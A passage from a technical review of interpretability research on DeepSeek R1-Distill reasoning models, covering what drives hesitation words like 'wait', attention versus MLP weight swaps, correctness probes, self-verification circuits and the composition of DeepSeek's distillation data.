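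They infer that more of the effect of reasoning training may come from domain knowledge than from mechanisms specific to reasoning. I don't think the counts can support this. They told the judge to use "reasoning" only for the distinctive manner of reasoning models, such as expressing doubt, correcting oneself and thinking aloud, and to count "therefore" as language and "let *x* be" as mathematics. Galichin and colleagues included "therefore" in their ten reasoning words, so the same feature could count as reasoning in one paper and language in the other.

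The labels also depend mostly on where a feature is active. A feature that is active on equals signs gets a mathematical label even if it makes a check more likely two lines later. The passages were mostly mathematics, which gives mathematical features many chances to appear. A count also gives equal weight to a feature that slightly affects the placement of a comma and one that changes the course of a solution.

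A separate test measured how well such labels predict when a feature activates. GPT-4o-mini described each feature from the passages that activate it most strongly, then used the description to pick out passages that activate the feature. Guessing would be right half the time. GPT-4o-mini was right 82% to 84% of the time on the strongest passages, slightly better than for ordinary MLP neurons, but only 69% to 73% of the time on passages drawn evenly from all those that activate a feature. A label based on a feature's strongest passages therefore often misses what the feature does when it activates less strongly.

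For comparison, the same judge labelled about 3% of MLP neurons as reasoning-related in both the base model and the R1-Distill model. The adapters seem to concentrate what changed, although the categories are rough.

### Tracing one "wait"

The most detailed result concerns a single word in a solution to the first problem of the 2025 AIME, which asks for the sum of all bases *b* greater than 9 in which 17 divides 97. In base *b* these numbers are *b* + 7 and 9*b* + 7. Since

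9*b* + 7 = 9(*b* + 7) − 56,

*b* + 7 has to divide 56, which leaves 21 and 49 as the possible values of *b*. After about 1,100 tokens, the adapter model had found both values and given their sum as 70, but its most likely next token was "Wait".

Hu and colleagues built an attribution graph for this prediction. The method starts from the score for "Wait" and works backwards through the network, dividing the score among whatever contributed to it. The nodes are the embeddings of earlier tokens, the active adapter features and the output scores. Base MLPs don't appear as nodes, but influence can pass through them, so the graph shows how the adapter features use the base model's computation.

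Most of the score came from what the paper calls hesitation output features, whose directions promote words such as "wait". Few other adapter features fed into these. The main ones were template features, which are active only on formatting tokens at the start of the prompt, such as the markers around the user's question. The rest of the influence on the output features came directly from the embeddings of ordinary tokens. Earlier hesitation words in the trace also contributed to the score.

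The graph has no meaningful path from the proposed answer, 70, to "Wait", and no adapter features for checking the answer or expressing uncertainty. On this evidence, the model wrote "Wait" because it was at a point in a reasoning trace where hesitation is common, not because it detected a problem with 70.

The answer of 70 was correct, so an error signal would not be expected there, and the missing path is little evidence about what happens after a mistake. Hu and colleagues describe similar graphs for a "wait" in the middle of a solution and for one that seems to follow from a typo in the prompt. A fairer test would change the answer in the same trace to 72 and compare the two graphs. Kou and colleagues found that inserted errors made OLMo-3 more likely to write "wait", so at least one model's hesitation depends partly on whether the working is right.

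The method could also miss an indirect effect. Attribution methods of this kind usually hold fixed which earlier positions each attention head reads from. If an odd-looking answer caused a head to attend to a different earlier step, the graph would show that step but not the answer that caused the change.

Hu and colleagues connect the direct influence of token embeddings with the base-derived backtracking direction that Ward and colleagues found, because the new features seem to rely on representations the base model already had. That is plausible, but the adapter model's attention comes from the R1-Distill model. A path from an embedding to an output feature therefore runs through both base MLPs and fine-tuned attention, and the graph can't separate the two. Hu and colleagues also recomputed when each feature would be active using the residual streams of the two original models. The results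 matched the adapter model much better with the R1-Distill model's streams than with the base model's, so many features depend on inputs that the base model does not supply in the same form. A breakdown for the hesitation features alone would show whether they are an exception.

### Removing the features and adding them back

A graph for one token can suggest a mechanism, but testing it requires intervening on whole responses. Hu and colleagues selected two kinds of features by fixed rules. Each of the 4,812 output features has "wait", "hmm", "but" or "alternatively" among the ten tokens it promotes most. Each of the 811 template features has at least 80% of its strongest activations at one position in the chat format. Together they make up about 2.5% of the adapter.

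The team removed these features from the full adapter, and in a separate experiment added only these features to the hybrid.

| Model | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|
| Full adapter | 5.5 |
| Without output features | 1.5 |
| Without output or template features | 0.5 |
| Hybrid | near 0 |
| Hybrid plus template features | 0.2 |
| Hybrid plus output features | 1.5 |
| Hybrid plus both | 8.2 |

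Removing both groups also cut the average response from 7,800 tokens to 3,500. Multiplying rate by length gives about 2 uses of "wait" in a typical response, down from about 43.

As the paper acknowledges, it is no surprise that removing features that promote "wait" leads to fewer uses of "wait". The results of adding features are more informative. If the two groups worked independently, adding both should have given a rate of about 1.7, but the rate was nearly five times that. This fits the graph, in which template features feed into output features. Modifying 50,000 randomly chosen features had a smaller effect than modifying these 5,623, so the result doesn't come from just disturbing the network.

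The combined rate of 8.2 is well above the full adapter's 5.5. Adding another 5,000 features, which are active just before hesitation words, brought the rate back to the normal level without changing the length of responses. Hu and colleagues think these features add variety to how the model continues. So the 5,623 features are enough to produce the word, but not at the trained model's rate.

### Shorter answers at little cost

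Without the hesitation features, accuracy did not change on MATH-500, GPQA Diamond or AMC 2023, a set of 40 American competition problems. On AMC 2023, the average response shrank from 7,200 tokens to 3,200. On the 2025 AIME, accuracy fell from 26% to 20%. Hu and colleagues ran each of the 30 problems ten times, so correct responses fell from 78 of 300 to about 60. If the responses are independent, the difference has a standard error of 3.4 points. The drop could be chance, though a real loss would be most likely to appear on the hardest problems.

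These experiments used the adapter model, which only approximates the model DeepSeek released. To test the released model, the team reversed the directions of the adapter's hesitation features and ran them alongside that model's own MLPs, so that each feature subtracted what it would normally add. This made the text incoherent at full strength, but at half strength it shortened responses and slightly reduced accuracy. The mechanism therefore seems to exist in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B itself, although subtracting features at half strength is a cruder test than deleting them.

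These results fit Kang and colleagues' finding that most re-checking changes nothing. *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same for revisions in four reasoning models. Removing most of the hesitation should therefore do little harm.

These results are harder to reconcile with Galichin and colleagues' word-banning experiment on R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which sharply lowered the model's AIME score. But that ban covered more than hesitation words, and it applied only at the output, when the network was already set to produce a banned word and had to output another instead. Removing features acts earlier, so the model may continue with the solution. The experiments also used different model families, and nobody seems to have run both on the same one.

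Hu and colleagues measured the frequency of a word, response length and accuracy. They didn't count how often the model abandoned an approach before and after the removal. If the model still switches approaches after the removal, using phrases such as "Let's try another method", the features control R1's expressions of hesitation more than its backtracking.

### The case for attention

In *Who Reasons in the Large Language Models?* (May 2025), Shao and Wu had instead hypothesised that reasoning depends mainly on attention's output projections. In an attention layer, each head gathers information from earlier positions, and the output projection matrix turns the heads' results into a vector for the residual stream.

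For their first piece of evidence, they subtracted each base model's weights from those of its R1-Distill version, for all six pairs, and measured the size of the difference for each type of matrix. The output projections changed most in five pairs and second most in the 1.5B pair. In the 14B and 32B pairs, they changed at least twice as much as any other type.

This pattern recurs in both the Qwen and Llama families, but the size of a weight change is a poor guide to its effect. If fine-tuning changes a matrix by Δ*W*, its output for an input *x* changes by Δ*W x*, which can be close to zero for every *x* the network produces. A much smaller change to another matrix could alter every sentence the model writes.

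Shao and Wu also started from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and replaced one type of weight matrix at a time with the R1-Distill model's version.

| Model | AIME 2024 (problems of 30) | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 2 | 2,421 |
| With distilled output projections | 6 | 5,418 |
| With distilled query, key and value matrices | 0 | 2,058 |
| With distilled MLPs | 0 | 15,532 |
| R1-Distill model | 7 | 11,892 |

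The other attention matrices, the queries, keys and values, determine which tokens each head attends to and what it copies from them. Only the output projections helped, and they nearly closed the gap. But the gain was four problems, and two equally good models would show a split at least as uneven as 2 to 6 about a quarter of the time.

The model with the distilled MLPs scored poorly, and its output repeated "walking speeds increase" and similar phrases. The network had broken down, so the result can't show whether those MLPs hold anything useful for reasoning. This transplant was also much larger than the one for the output projections, since at this model size the MLPs contain more than a billion weights and the output projections about 66 million.

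Shao and Wu report that the effect on accuracy disappeared at 7B, the size that Hu and colleagues studied. The distilled output projections made responses longer but did not notably improve results on hard mathematics. Shao and Wu suspect a mismatch in the normalisation layers, but swapping those too did not help. Hu and colleagues retuned normalisation in their own hybrid, also with almost no effect, which makes a mismatch less likely.

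### Training only the output projections

For larger models, Shao and Wu trained weights instead of swapping them. They fine-tuned only some of the matrices in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, using 1,000 reasoning traces. The result is a new model trained on known data, not one of DeepSeek's pairs.

| Weights trained | AIME 2024 (%) | MATH-500 (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7 | 83.6 | 48.5 |
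| Embeddings and output layer | 20.0 | 75.6 | 44.4 |
| Those plus output projections | 36.7 | 89.0 | 52.0 |
| Those plus all attention matrices | 30.0 | 88.6 | 52.5 |
| All | 36.7 | 90.6 | 59.1 |

Training the output projections along with the embeddings and output layer gave the same AIME score as training everything. It recovered about three quarters of the gain on MATH-500 and a third of the gain on GPQA Diamond. Training failed to converge without the embeddings and output layer. Training only those two parts lowered scores on two benchmarks, so the improvement seems to depend on the output projections.

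The table has no row in which the MLPs change and attention stays fixed, so the experiment shows that training the output projections can produce much of the improvement, but not that it works better than training the MLPs. The evaluation also appended "Wait" to the model's reasoning twice to prolong it, which means some of the hesitation came from the test rather than the trained weights.

A different experiment on the same starting model suggests that the MLPs matter more. Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, added very small trainable changes to both the attention and the MLP matrices. Deleting the MLP changes afterwards reduced performance more than deleting the attention changes did on all three benchmarks. The two results are compatible, because a network may be able to learn a behaviour through its output projections when nothing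 else can change, and still learn it mostly through its MLPs when both can change.

### Whether the two results conflict

The two teams' results agree on the 7B pair. Hu and colleagues' hybrid takes every weight outside the MLPs from the distilled model, including the output projections, and it hardly reasons. Shao and Wu's 7B swap transplants a subset of those weights, and it doesn't improve accuracy on hard problems either. Both teams also saw somewhat longer responses. They reach different conclusions because Shao and Wu base theirs on the 1.5B swap and the training runs at 14B and 32B.

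Setting out the possible combinations of attention and MLP weights shows what is missing.

| | Base MLPs | Distilled MLPs |
|---|---|---|
| Base attention | Base | Breaks down (tested at 1.5B) |
| Distilled attention | Little reasoning (tested at 7B) | R1-Distill model |

Either mixed network could fail to produce hesitation even if the attention and MLP changes mattered equally. Suppose hesitation depends on a signal that attention carries forward, multiplied by how strongly the MLPs respond to it. Let both factors be 0.1 in the base and 1 in the R1-Distill model. The product is 0.01 in the base, 0.1 in either mixed network and 1 in the R1-Distill model. Replacing either the MLPs or the attention weights in the R1-Distill model with those from the base therefore removes 90% of the effect. A researcher who tried only one replacement would attribute hesitation to whichever part they had replaced.

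The template features are active at the start of the prompt, while the output features act thousands of tokens later. MLPs work on each position separately, so only attention can carry the signal from the early positions to the later ones. The fine-tuned attention weights may be important for this, or the base model's attention may already do it well enough. The adapters can't be used to test which is true, because they always run with the R1-Distill model's attention.

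The adapters' success therefore shows only that a sparse change to the MLPs restores most of the behaviour when attention has already changed, not that it would do so in the base model.

### Heads that affect reasoning and its length

Two further studies looked at individual attention heads in R1-Distill models. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, searched for heads that matter in the 1.5B and 7B R1-Distill models but not in their baselines, then disabled five to ten of them by setting their output to zero.

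| Model | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) | AMC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 30.0 | 26.6 | 66.2 |
| 1.5B, new heads disabled | 26.6 | 16.6 | 59.0 |
| 7B | 40.0 | 43.3 | 81.9 |
| 7B, new heads disabled | 53.3 | 46.6 | 78.3 |

Contrary to the paper's description, the loss is consistent only for the smaller model. In the 7B model, disabling the heads raised the 2024 AIME score by four problems and the 2025 score by one. Disabling heads that mattered only in the baseline had just as large an effect on the 2024 score. With only 30 problems per exam, the 7B results show no clear role for the new heads.

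Park and colleagues found the heads by contrasting openings typical of the R1-Distill models, such as "Okay, so I have this problem", with openings typical of the baselines, such as "To determine". A head that helps switch the model into R1's conversational voice would stand out in this comparison whether or not it contributes to reasoning. They also treated each layer's MLP as a single unit. They found that all of the baseline's MLPs were still active after distillation, but an MLP can stay active while computing something quite different.

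The evidence that attention controls the length of a trace is better. Sun, Yan and Weng (2025), in *ThinkEdit*, compared traces of more than 1,000 tokens with traces of fewer than 100 and took the difference of means as a direction for length. They then found the 2% of heads that push hardest towards short traces and edited their output projections. If *v* is the direction for short reasoning, scaled to length 1, the edit is

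*W* → *W*(*I* − *vv*ᵀ),

which removes whatever those heads would have written along *v* and leaves the rest of their output alone.

The edit changes about 0.1% of the model's weights. In R1-Distill-Llama-8B, it raised accuracy on GSM8K from 82.3% to 89.0%, averaged over ten runs. Among the shortest 5% of MATH-500 responses, average length rose from 160 tokens to 305 and accuracy from 82.0% to 92.8%, although the shortest responses before and after the edit may be to different problems. Average length over all responses hardly changed.

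Output projections therefore help determine how long an R1-Distill model reasons, at least when it would otherwise stop very early. Sun and colleagues did not examine the base model, so their result can't show whether fine-tuning gave the heads this role or whether they already had it. Measuring Llama-3.1-8B the same way on the same traces would help answer that.

The most useful experiment for resolving the dispute over MLPs and attention would be a complete set of swaps on one pair, scored on the same problems and with a count of how many responses break down. For the 7B pair, the Hugging Face account nathu0 already hosts trained adapters at several levels of sparsity and the text used to train them. A quick first test would be to run one of these adapters with the base's attention. If the model began to hesitate, the MLP changes would be enough to produce hesitation. If it didn't, the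 adapter might need the new attention weights, or it might only be poorly suited to a network it was never trained with. Distinguishing between these explanations would require training a new adapter with the base's attention.

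## Finding self-verification in the activations

The attribution graph that Hu and colleagues traced had no path from the proposed answer to "Wait", but the network's activations could still have carried information about whether the answer was right. If an R1-Distill model works out 17 × 6 and writes 112 instead of 102, its activations may differ from those that follow a correct result, and so carry information about the error. The model may then check the answer by recomputing the product, and the information about the error may be what caused it to do so.

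A model may detect an error and continue without correcting it, or it may recheck every result whether or not it has detected an error. Baek and Tegmark found features in their crosscoders that are active when a model checks its computations, but this doesn't explain why the model starts a check.

### Reading correctness with a probe

In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for information about correctness in QwQ-32B and every R1-Distill model except the 14B one.

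1. Each model solved problems from GSM8K, MATH, AIME and KnowLogic. The team discarded responses that ran past 30,000 tokens.
2. They split each trace into paragraphs and started a new chunk at any paragraph with one of seven cues, including "wait", "verify" and "another way".
3. Gemini 2.0 Flash extracted the answer from each chunk and compared it with the correct one. The team merged chunks without an answer into the nearest chunk that had one.
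4. They saved the last layer's activations at the final token of each chunk and trained a probe to predict whether the answer was right.

The probe could have a small hidden layer, but a linear probe was among the ten best in 15 of the 24 combinations of model and dataset.

The table gives each probe's accuracy and, after the slash, its expected calibration error (ECE). To compute the ECE, one groups answers by the probability that the probe assigned to them and compares each group's average probability with the share that were right:

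ECE = Σ (*n*ᵦ / *N*) · |share right in group *b* − average probability in group *b*|,

where *n*ᵦ is the number of answers in group *b* and *N* is the total. If the probe gives 100 answers a probability of 0.9 and 80 of them are right, the gap for that group is 0.1.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76% / 0.04 | 84% / 0.04 | 83% / 0.14 | 72% / 0.09 |
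| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 84% / 0.02 | 87% / 0.03 | 78% / 0.09 | 69% / 0.06 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 89% / 0.01 | 89% / 0.06 | 91% / 0.13 | 70% / 0.10 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 77% / 0.05 | 80% / 0.03 | 85% / 0.10 | 62% / 0.07 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 91% / 0.03 | 89% / 0.07 | 75% / 0.10 | 67% / 0.03 |
| QwQ-32B | 83% / 0.03 | 87% / 0.13 | 82% / 0.08 | 78% / 0.03 |

Most of the probes are well calibrated, though the paper's text puts the error below 0.1 and three of the values are higher.

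Accuracy is harder to interpret because right and wrong answers are seldom equally common. For the Llama 8B model on AIME, 37% of the answers that the probe classified as right were right, and it identified 38% of the right ones. Since its accuracy was 85%, only about 12% of the answers were right, and always predicting "wrong" would have scored about 88%. The same calculation for MATH gives about 70% right answers, so the probe's 80% accuracy there is an improvement over always predicting "right".

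ROC-AUC avoids this problem. It is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. For the Llama 8B model it was 0.82 on GSM8K, 0.84 on MATH, 0.80 on AIME and 0.67 on KnowLogic, so the activations carry information about correctness, even on AIME.

A probe trained on MATH did as well on GSM8K (0.83) as one trained on GSM8K itself. On AIME it still ranked answers fairly well, at 0.76, but its ECE rose to 0.28, so its probabilities were no longer reliable. The probe trained on GSM8K scored only 0.56 on KnowLogic. The direction therefore seems to be partly specific to mathematics. (The paper's transfer tables for the other models repeat the Llama 8B values for probes tested on their own dataset, so the changes they list are unreliable.)

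### What else the probe could be reading

A probe can predict whether an answer is correct from the problem's difficulty alone. If a model got every intermediate answer right on 50 easy problems and every one wrong on 50 hard ones, a probe that detected only difficulty would have a perfect ROC-AUC. Zhang, Chen and colleagues don't report how well their probes separate right from wrong answers to the same problem.

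One of their results makes this concern more serious. They trained probes on the Llama 8B model at earlier points in each chunk, before the model reached its answer. Accuracy was about 65% a tenth of the way through, 69% at the halfway point and 79% at best. Early in a chunk, the model may not yet have made the mistake the probe is supposed to detect, so the probe is probably responding to the problem's difficulty or the choice of approach. The rise towards the end is better evidence that the activations reflect the result itself.

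Probe results from the last layer are also hard to interpret because that layer is so close to the output. If a model tends to stop after right answers and write "Wait" after wrong ones, the probe could be detecting the next token rather than whether the answer is right.

Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, make a similar objection and add two more. They point out that MATH was public before these models were trained, so the probe may partly detect memorised answers. They also object to leaving out unfinished responses. When they ran R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on the 2025 AIME, 56.7% of traces exceeded 10,000 tokens. However, the 10,000-token limit applied only to an experiment on MATH, and the main probing data allowed 30,000 tokens.

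A probe can detect that an answer is wrong without locating the step where the reasoning failed. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil and Belkhiter, 2026) tested probes on reasoning models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. In the 8B model's incorrect traces, a calibrated correctness probe applied halfway through the trace missed 81% of the cases in which a single step had made the trace unrecoverable. No single probe located the failing step more accurately than a rule based only on the length of the trace.

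### Using the probe to stop early

If the activations show that an answer is right, the model could in principle stop reasoning there. Zhang, Chen and colleagues ran R1-Distill-Llama-8B on MATH and used the probe to estimate the probability that each answer in a trace was correct. They cut the trace at the first answer whose probability was above a threshold.

| Rule | Accuracy | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|
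| Let the model finish | 88.6% | – |
| Stop above 0.90 | 88.6% | 19% |
| Stop above 0.85 | 88.2% | 24% |

Stopping at a probe threshold of 0.80 gave 87.4% accuracy, compared with about 82.5% for stopping after a fixed number of answers at a similar length. The probe therefore identified better stopping points than a simple count would. This comparison matters because Kang and colleagues found that most re-checking in these models changes nothing, so almost any early stop might lose little accuracy.

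The paper concludes that reasoning models encode whether an answer is correct but fail to use that information. The experiment supports the narrower claim that the model often continues reasoning when a trained probe would stop. The model may still use the information to determine how thorough its next check is.

### The comparison with a model that doesn't reason at length

Zhang, Chen and colleagues suggest that training on long traces enhances this encoding. Their evidence is that a probe for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did much worse on MATH than the one for R1-Distill-Llama-8B, but the distilled model was not trained from the Instruct model.

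The comparison varied the text as well as the model. The Instruct model's probe read the end of that model's short solutions, while the R1-Distill model's probe read long traces in which earlier checks may already have established whether the answer was correct. Any competent reader can infer from a sentence such as "both methods give 12" that 12 is probably right. The gap could therefore come from the text, even if both models would represent identical text equally well.

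Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) come closer to a paired comparison in *Reasoning as State Transition*. They probed seven models of the Qwen2.5-7B series, including Qwen2.5-Math-7B and R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Their probe predicted the right option in true-or-false and multiple-choice problems from the last layer's activations after the question, before the model had written anything.

Further training usually improved these predictions by less than 5 percentage points. On multiple-choice MATH problems, the largest gain by any model over the general Qwen2.5-7B was 12 points for the probe and 54 points for the model's written answers. Most of the improvement from training therefore appears only once the model starts writing. These gains are measured from the general model, so they don't isolate the effect of DeepSeek's fine-tuning.

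This probe looks for the solution to a problem, not an error in what the model has just written. But Zhang, Li and colleagues also report that the meaning of the generated text drives the change in activations during a trace, while differences between the models' weights matter little. If that also holds for correctness, a probe on the base model should do nearly as well as one on the R1-Distill model when both models read the same trace.

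### A circuit for checking against a target

How a check works is easier to learn from a task in which the right result is visible. *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model* (Lee, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses CountDown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. With the numbers 20, 14 and 40 and a target of 28, one solution is 40 × 14 / 20.

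The researchers trained their main model themselves from Qwen2.5-3B instead of using one of DeepSeek's. They used reinforcement learning in the style of R1-Zero, and the model learned to list attempts in a fixed format and label each one "(this works)" or, for a target of 28, "(not 28)". This format let them examine the network just as it was about to choose a label.

Linear probes at that moment separated successful from failed attempts with more than 90% accuracy in most layers. Adding the probe's direction to the activations could make the model wrongly report success. In one example the target was 46, but the steered model reached 52 and wrote "Yes, we got it!" Lee and colleagues give only a few such examples and treat the steering as a side experiment.

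They then looked for the weights involved. An MLP's output is a weighted sum of fixed vectors,

MLP(*x*) = Σ *m*ⱼ(*x*) *v*ⱼ,

where the input *x* determines each weight *m*ⱼ. In every layer they took the 50 vectors *v*ⱼ closest to the probe's direction for success. Many of these promoted words such as "success" and "correct". Setting such vectors to zero made the model less certain, but "this" remained its most likely next word, so they can't be the whole mechanism.

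Attention mattered more. When the model reached the target, 33 of its 576 heads directed at least 10% of their attention to the target number in the prompt. Disabling all 33 almost always stopped the model from recognising a correct solution, and it kept searching. Lee and colleagues then ranked the heads by how strongly their output weights would activate the MLP vectors for success, and found that disabling just three heads, all in layer 17, had nearly the same effect and reduced the activation of most of those vectors to about zero or below.

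This suggests that the heads attend back to the target and, when the result matches, their output activates the MLP vectors, which causes the model to write "this works". Other ways of choosing heads produced other small sets that also disabled verification, so these three heads are an important part of a larger circuit.

However, the model labels every attempt as part of its output format, whether or not anything looks wrong. The experiment therefore shows how the model judges an attempt, but not what makes an R1-Distill model start checking. CountDown also puts the target in the prompt, whereas a model checking a proof or an integral has no such target to compare its result with.

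### The base and the 14B distilled model

Lee and colleagues repeated the interventions on Qwen2.5-3B, the base of their trained model, with five solved examples in the prompt so that it would follow the same format. Disabling the heads that attend to the target again disrupted nearly all of the model's verification, though it sometimes corrected itself afterward. Disabling only the three heads in layer 17 had less effect. They suggest that reinforcement learning strengthened an existing mechanism and concentrated it in fewer heads. This compares a base model directly with its trained version, but the training was reinforcement learning on one puzzle, not distillation.

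They also tested R1-Distill-Qwen-14B with the same kind of prompt. It had similar MLP vectors, but many more heads attended to the target (552 of 1,920, using a lower threshold of 5% because the prompt was longer). Disabling a smaller set of 351 heads had a stronger effect, but this intervention is much less targeted because it affects 18% of the model's heads, compared with 0.5% in the 3B model.

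Even then, the 14B model usually recovered. For example, it labelled a correct solution as wrong and then wrote "Wait, 68 - 11 + 5 is 62 so that works." Lee and colleagues think this hints at a larger verification circuit. But they disabled the heads only when the model was about to label an attempt, so the same heads may have detected the mistake once they were active again.

Either way, the R1-Distill model wrote "Wait" after a real error and then fixed it, whereas the "Wait" that Hu and colleagues traced followed a correct answer. Some uses of the word may respond to errors while others are habit. Lee and colleagues did not run the experiment on Qwen2.5-14B, so it's unclear which parts of this behaviour came from distillation.

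### Can confidence cause or prevent a check?

The most direct causal evidence in an R1-Distill model concerns confidence, which is related to correctness but different from it. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues, 2026) studied R1-Distill-Qwen-32B alongside Qwen3-32B and OLMo 3 32B Think. The distilled model proposed only one distinct answer in 87.6% of its traces, but stated that answer 4.7 times on average.

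At each proposed answer, Cheng and colleagues appended a sentence asking the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 9. They took the difference of means between activations at high and low ratings, then added this confidence direction at the end of proposed answers in ordinary traces. They compared it with a commitment direction, which they computed from the contrast between a trace's final proposal and its earlier ones. The results for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B were:

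| Direction | Change in probability of a backtracking word (added / subtracted) | Change in stated confidence (added / subtracted) |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | −0.34 / +0.40 | +0.9 / −5.2 |
| Commitment | −0.38 / +0.43 | +0.3 / −0.3 |

Both directions control the next word, but only the first has much effect on stated confidence. They are also nearly at right angles, with an average cosine similarity of 0.03 across the three models. There are apparently at least two ways to make the model reconsider.

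Steering shows that a change in confidence can trigger or prevent reconsideration, but models may not normally reconsider for this reason. Cheng and colleagues measured, without steering, how far activations lay along the confidence direction at each proposal. In the two models that were trained with reinforcement learning, this position predicted whether the model would stop there, with rank correlations of 0.49 and 0.64. In the distilled model, the correlation was zero. Yet in all three models, the position correlated with the probability of a backtracking word. These results are hard to reconcile because a backtracking word seldom follows a final answer.

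The contrast is consistent with distilled models having learned where R1 expresses hesitation without fully learning why. But the three models also differ in their base models and training data, and Cheng and colleagues tested none of the base models.

Results from R1 itself also fit this reading. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) probed the full R1 and GPT-OSS-120B for the answer each model currently favoured. The models backtracked almost only in responses where that answer shifted a great deal. R1's backtracking may therefore track real uncertainty, even if the distilled models partly copy its surface form. But the finding is about whole responses, and a hard problem could produce both the shifts and the backtracking without one causing the other.

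Nwadike and colleagues tested directions for correctness itself. They trained a 3-million-parameter model from scratch on an arithmetic search task similar to CountDown, in which a special token marks each return to an earlier state. By the end of a trace, probes predicted whether the final answer would be right with an ROC-AUC of about 0.94. Steering with these directions didn't help. In one of the best results, steering corrected 5 of 256 answers but made 4 correct ones wrong.

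This is a useful warning against treating an accurate probe as evidence of a mechanism, but requiring better answers is a demanding test. Adding a "correct" direction doesn't change the calculation the model has already written. If the model used the direction to verify its work, adding it might make the model accept a mistake, as it did in Lee and colleagues' example. A test of self-verification should measure whether the model goes back over its work.

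### Heads that follow the trace

In *From Reasoning to Answer*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied attention in the 1.5B, 7B and Llama 8B distilled models while the models wrote the final answer after reasoning. They found that the heads that attend most to the reasoning trace, which they call reasoning-focus heads, are mainly in the middle layers, such as layers 8 to 16 of 32 in the Llama model.

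As the model writes its answer, such a head attends to the steps of the trace in order, from the earliest onward. Its path often ends near "wait" or "alternatively", words that tend to appear after a completed solution. In some examples, the head follows several parallel paths, which may correspond to a first solution and a later check of it.

The heads can help explain mistakes. R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B should have simplified an expression to 6*r*² − 4*r* − 24, but it dropped the −24 after writing in its trace that the constant term was 0. As it wrote that the constant was 0, one of the heads was attending strongly to an earlier remark that 0*r*³ is just 0. The model seems to have confused the missing cubic term with the constant.

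To test whether the answer depends on the trace, Zhang, Lin and colleagues used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. They built pairs of questions with different answers, such as whether a pentagon has 5 or 6 sides and whether a hexagon has 5 or 6 sides. When they copied the residual stream at the token where the trace states the answer, the model's preference moved up to about halfway from one final answer to the other. The effect passed from the trace to the answer in the middle layers, roughly where the reasoning-focus heads are.

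The researchers patched the residual stream and did not disable the heads, so their only evidence linking self-verification to those particular heads is location. They also made no comparison with a base model. Any language model that copies a result from earlier text needs heads of this general kind, and fine-tuning may have changed them very little. The main analysis covers the final answer, so it provides little evidence about what starts a check inside the trace.

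### The test that would connect the three claims

None of these studies applies the same correctness probe to both models in a pair on identical text and then intervenes on the probe's direction. The Llama 8B pair would suit such an experiment.

1. Collect problems on which the R1-Distill model reached both right and wrong intermediate results. Add copies of correct passages with one number changed. Comparing results within each problem removes difficulty as an explanation.
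2. Run both models over the same passages and save the residual stream at every layer, at the end of the result and before any hesitation word.
3. Train one probe on the base's activations and another on the R1-Distill model's, and test both on new problems. Train a third classifier on simple properties of the text, such as its length, to see how much they predict by themselves.
4. Take the probe's direction *w*, scaled to length 1, and give a correct passage the value that its incorrect copy has along *w*:

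   *h*(right) → *h*(right) + *w*[*w*·*h*(wrong) − *w*·*h*(right)].

5. Let each model continue from there and count the checks. Do the reverse for incorrect passages, and repeat with random directions and changes of the same size.

The exchange in step 4 moves the activations only as far as a real error would, while ordinary steering often pushes them much further. The labelling rules in *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) are a good starting point for step 5. They distinguish checks that expose and repair an error from checks that leave the conclusion unchanged, giving the outcome priority over words such as "verify".

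Suppose the R1-Distill model checks 60% of wrong results and 50% of right ones. Most of its checking then doesn't depend on whether the result is right, and information about correctness accounts for a difference of 10 percentage points. If the exchange raises checking after right results from 50% to 60%, the direction carries all of that information. If it raises checking only to 52%, most of the effect goes through something other than the direction.

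If both probes work equally well but the exchange affects only the R1-Distill model, fine-tuning probably linked checking to information the base model already had, which would match what Ward and colleagues found for backtracking. If the base model's probe fails and the R1-Distill model's succeeds, fine-tuning made the information easier to read. Each model has its own probe, so a simple rotation of the direction couldn't explain the difference.

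The exchange might also change nothing in either model. The relevant information may still lie outside the one direction the probe found, so a researcher should exchange the whole residual stream at that position before concluding that the checks are pure habit.

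## What the unreleased training data leave undetermined

Swapping a network's internal representations of correct and incorrect results could show that an R1-Distill model rechecks its work because it has detected a mistake, but not why fine-tuning produced this behavior. Explaining that requires knowing what was in the training text, which DeepSeek has described but not released.

### What DeepSeek disclosed

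The first version of *DeepSeek-R1*, from January 2025, described about 600,000 reasoning samples and about 200,000 others, and listed the filters. Gibney reported that DeepSeek added details about its training data in response to peer review. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* now breaks the set down by subject. The last two columns below are calculated from the supplement's counts and average lengths.

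| Subject | Samples | Average tokens | Share of samples | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 395,285 | 6,094 | 49.1% | 55.9% |
| Code | 211,129 | 7,436 | 26.2% | 36.4% |
| Science (STEM) | 10,124 | 4,929 | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Logic | 10,395 | 2,739 | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| General | 177,812 | 1,420 | 22.1% | 5.9% |
| Total | 804,745 | 5,355 | 100% | 100% |

The whole set contains about 4.3 billion tokens. General data make up 22% of the samples but only 6% of the tokens, so their influence depends on whether DeepSeek averaged the training loss over samples or over tokens. The published settings don't include this detail.

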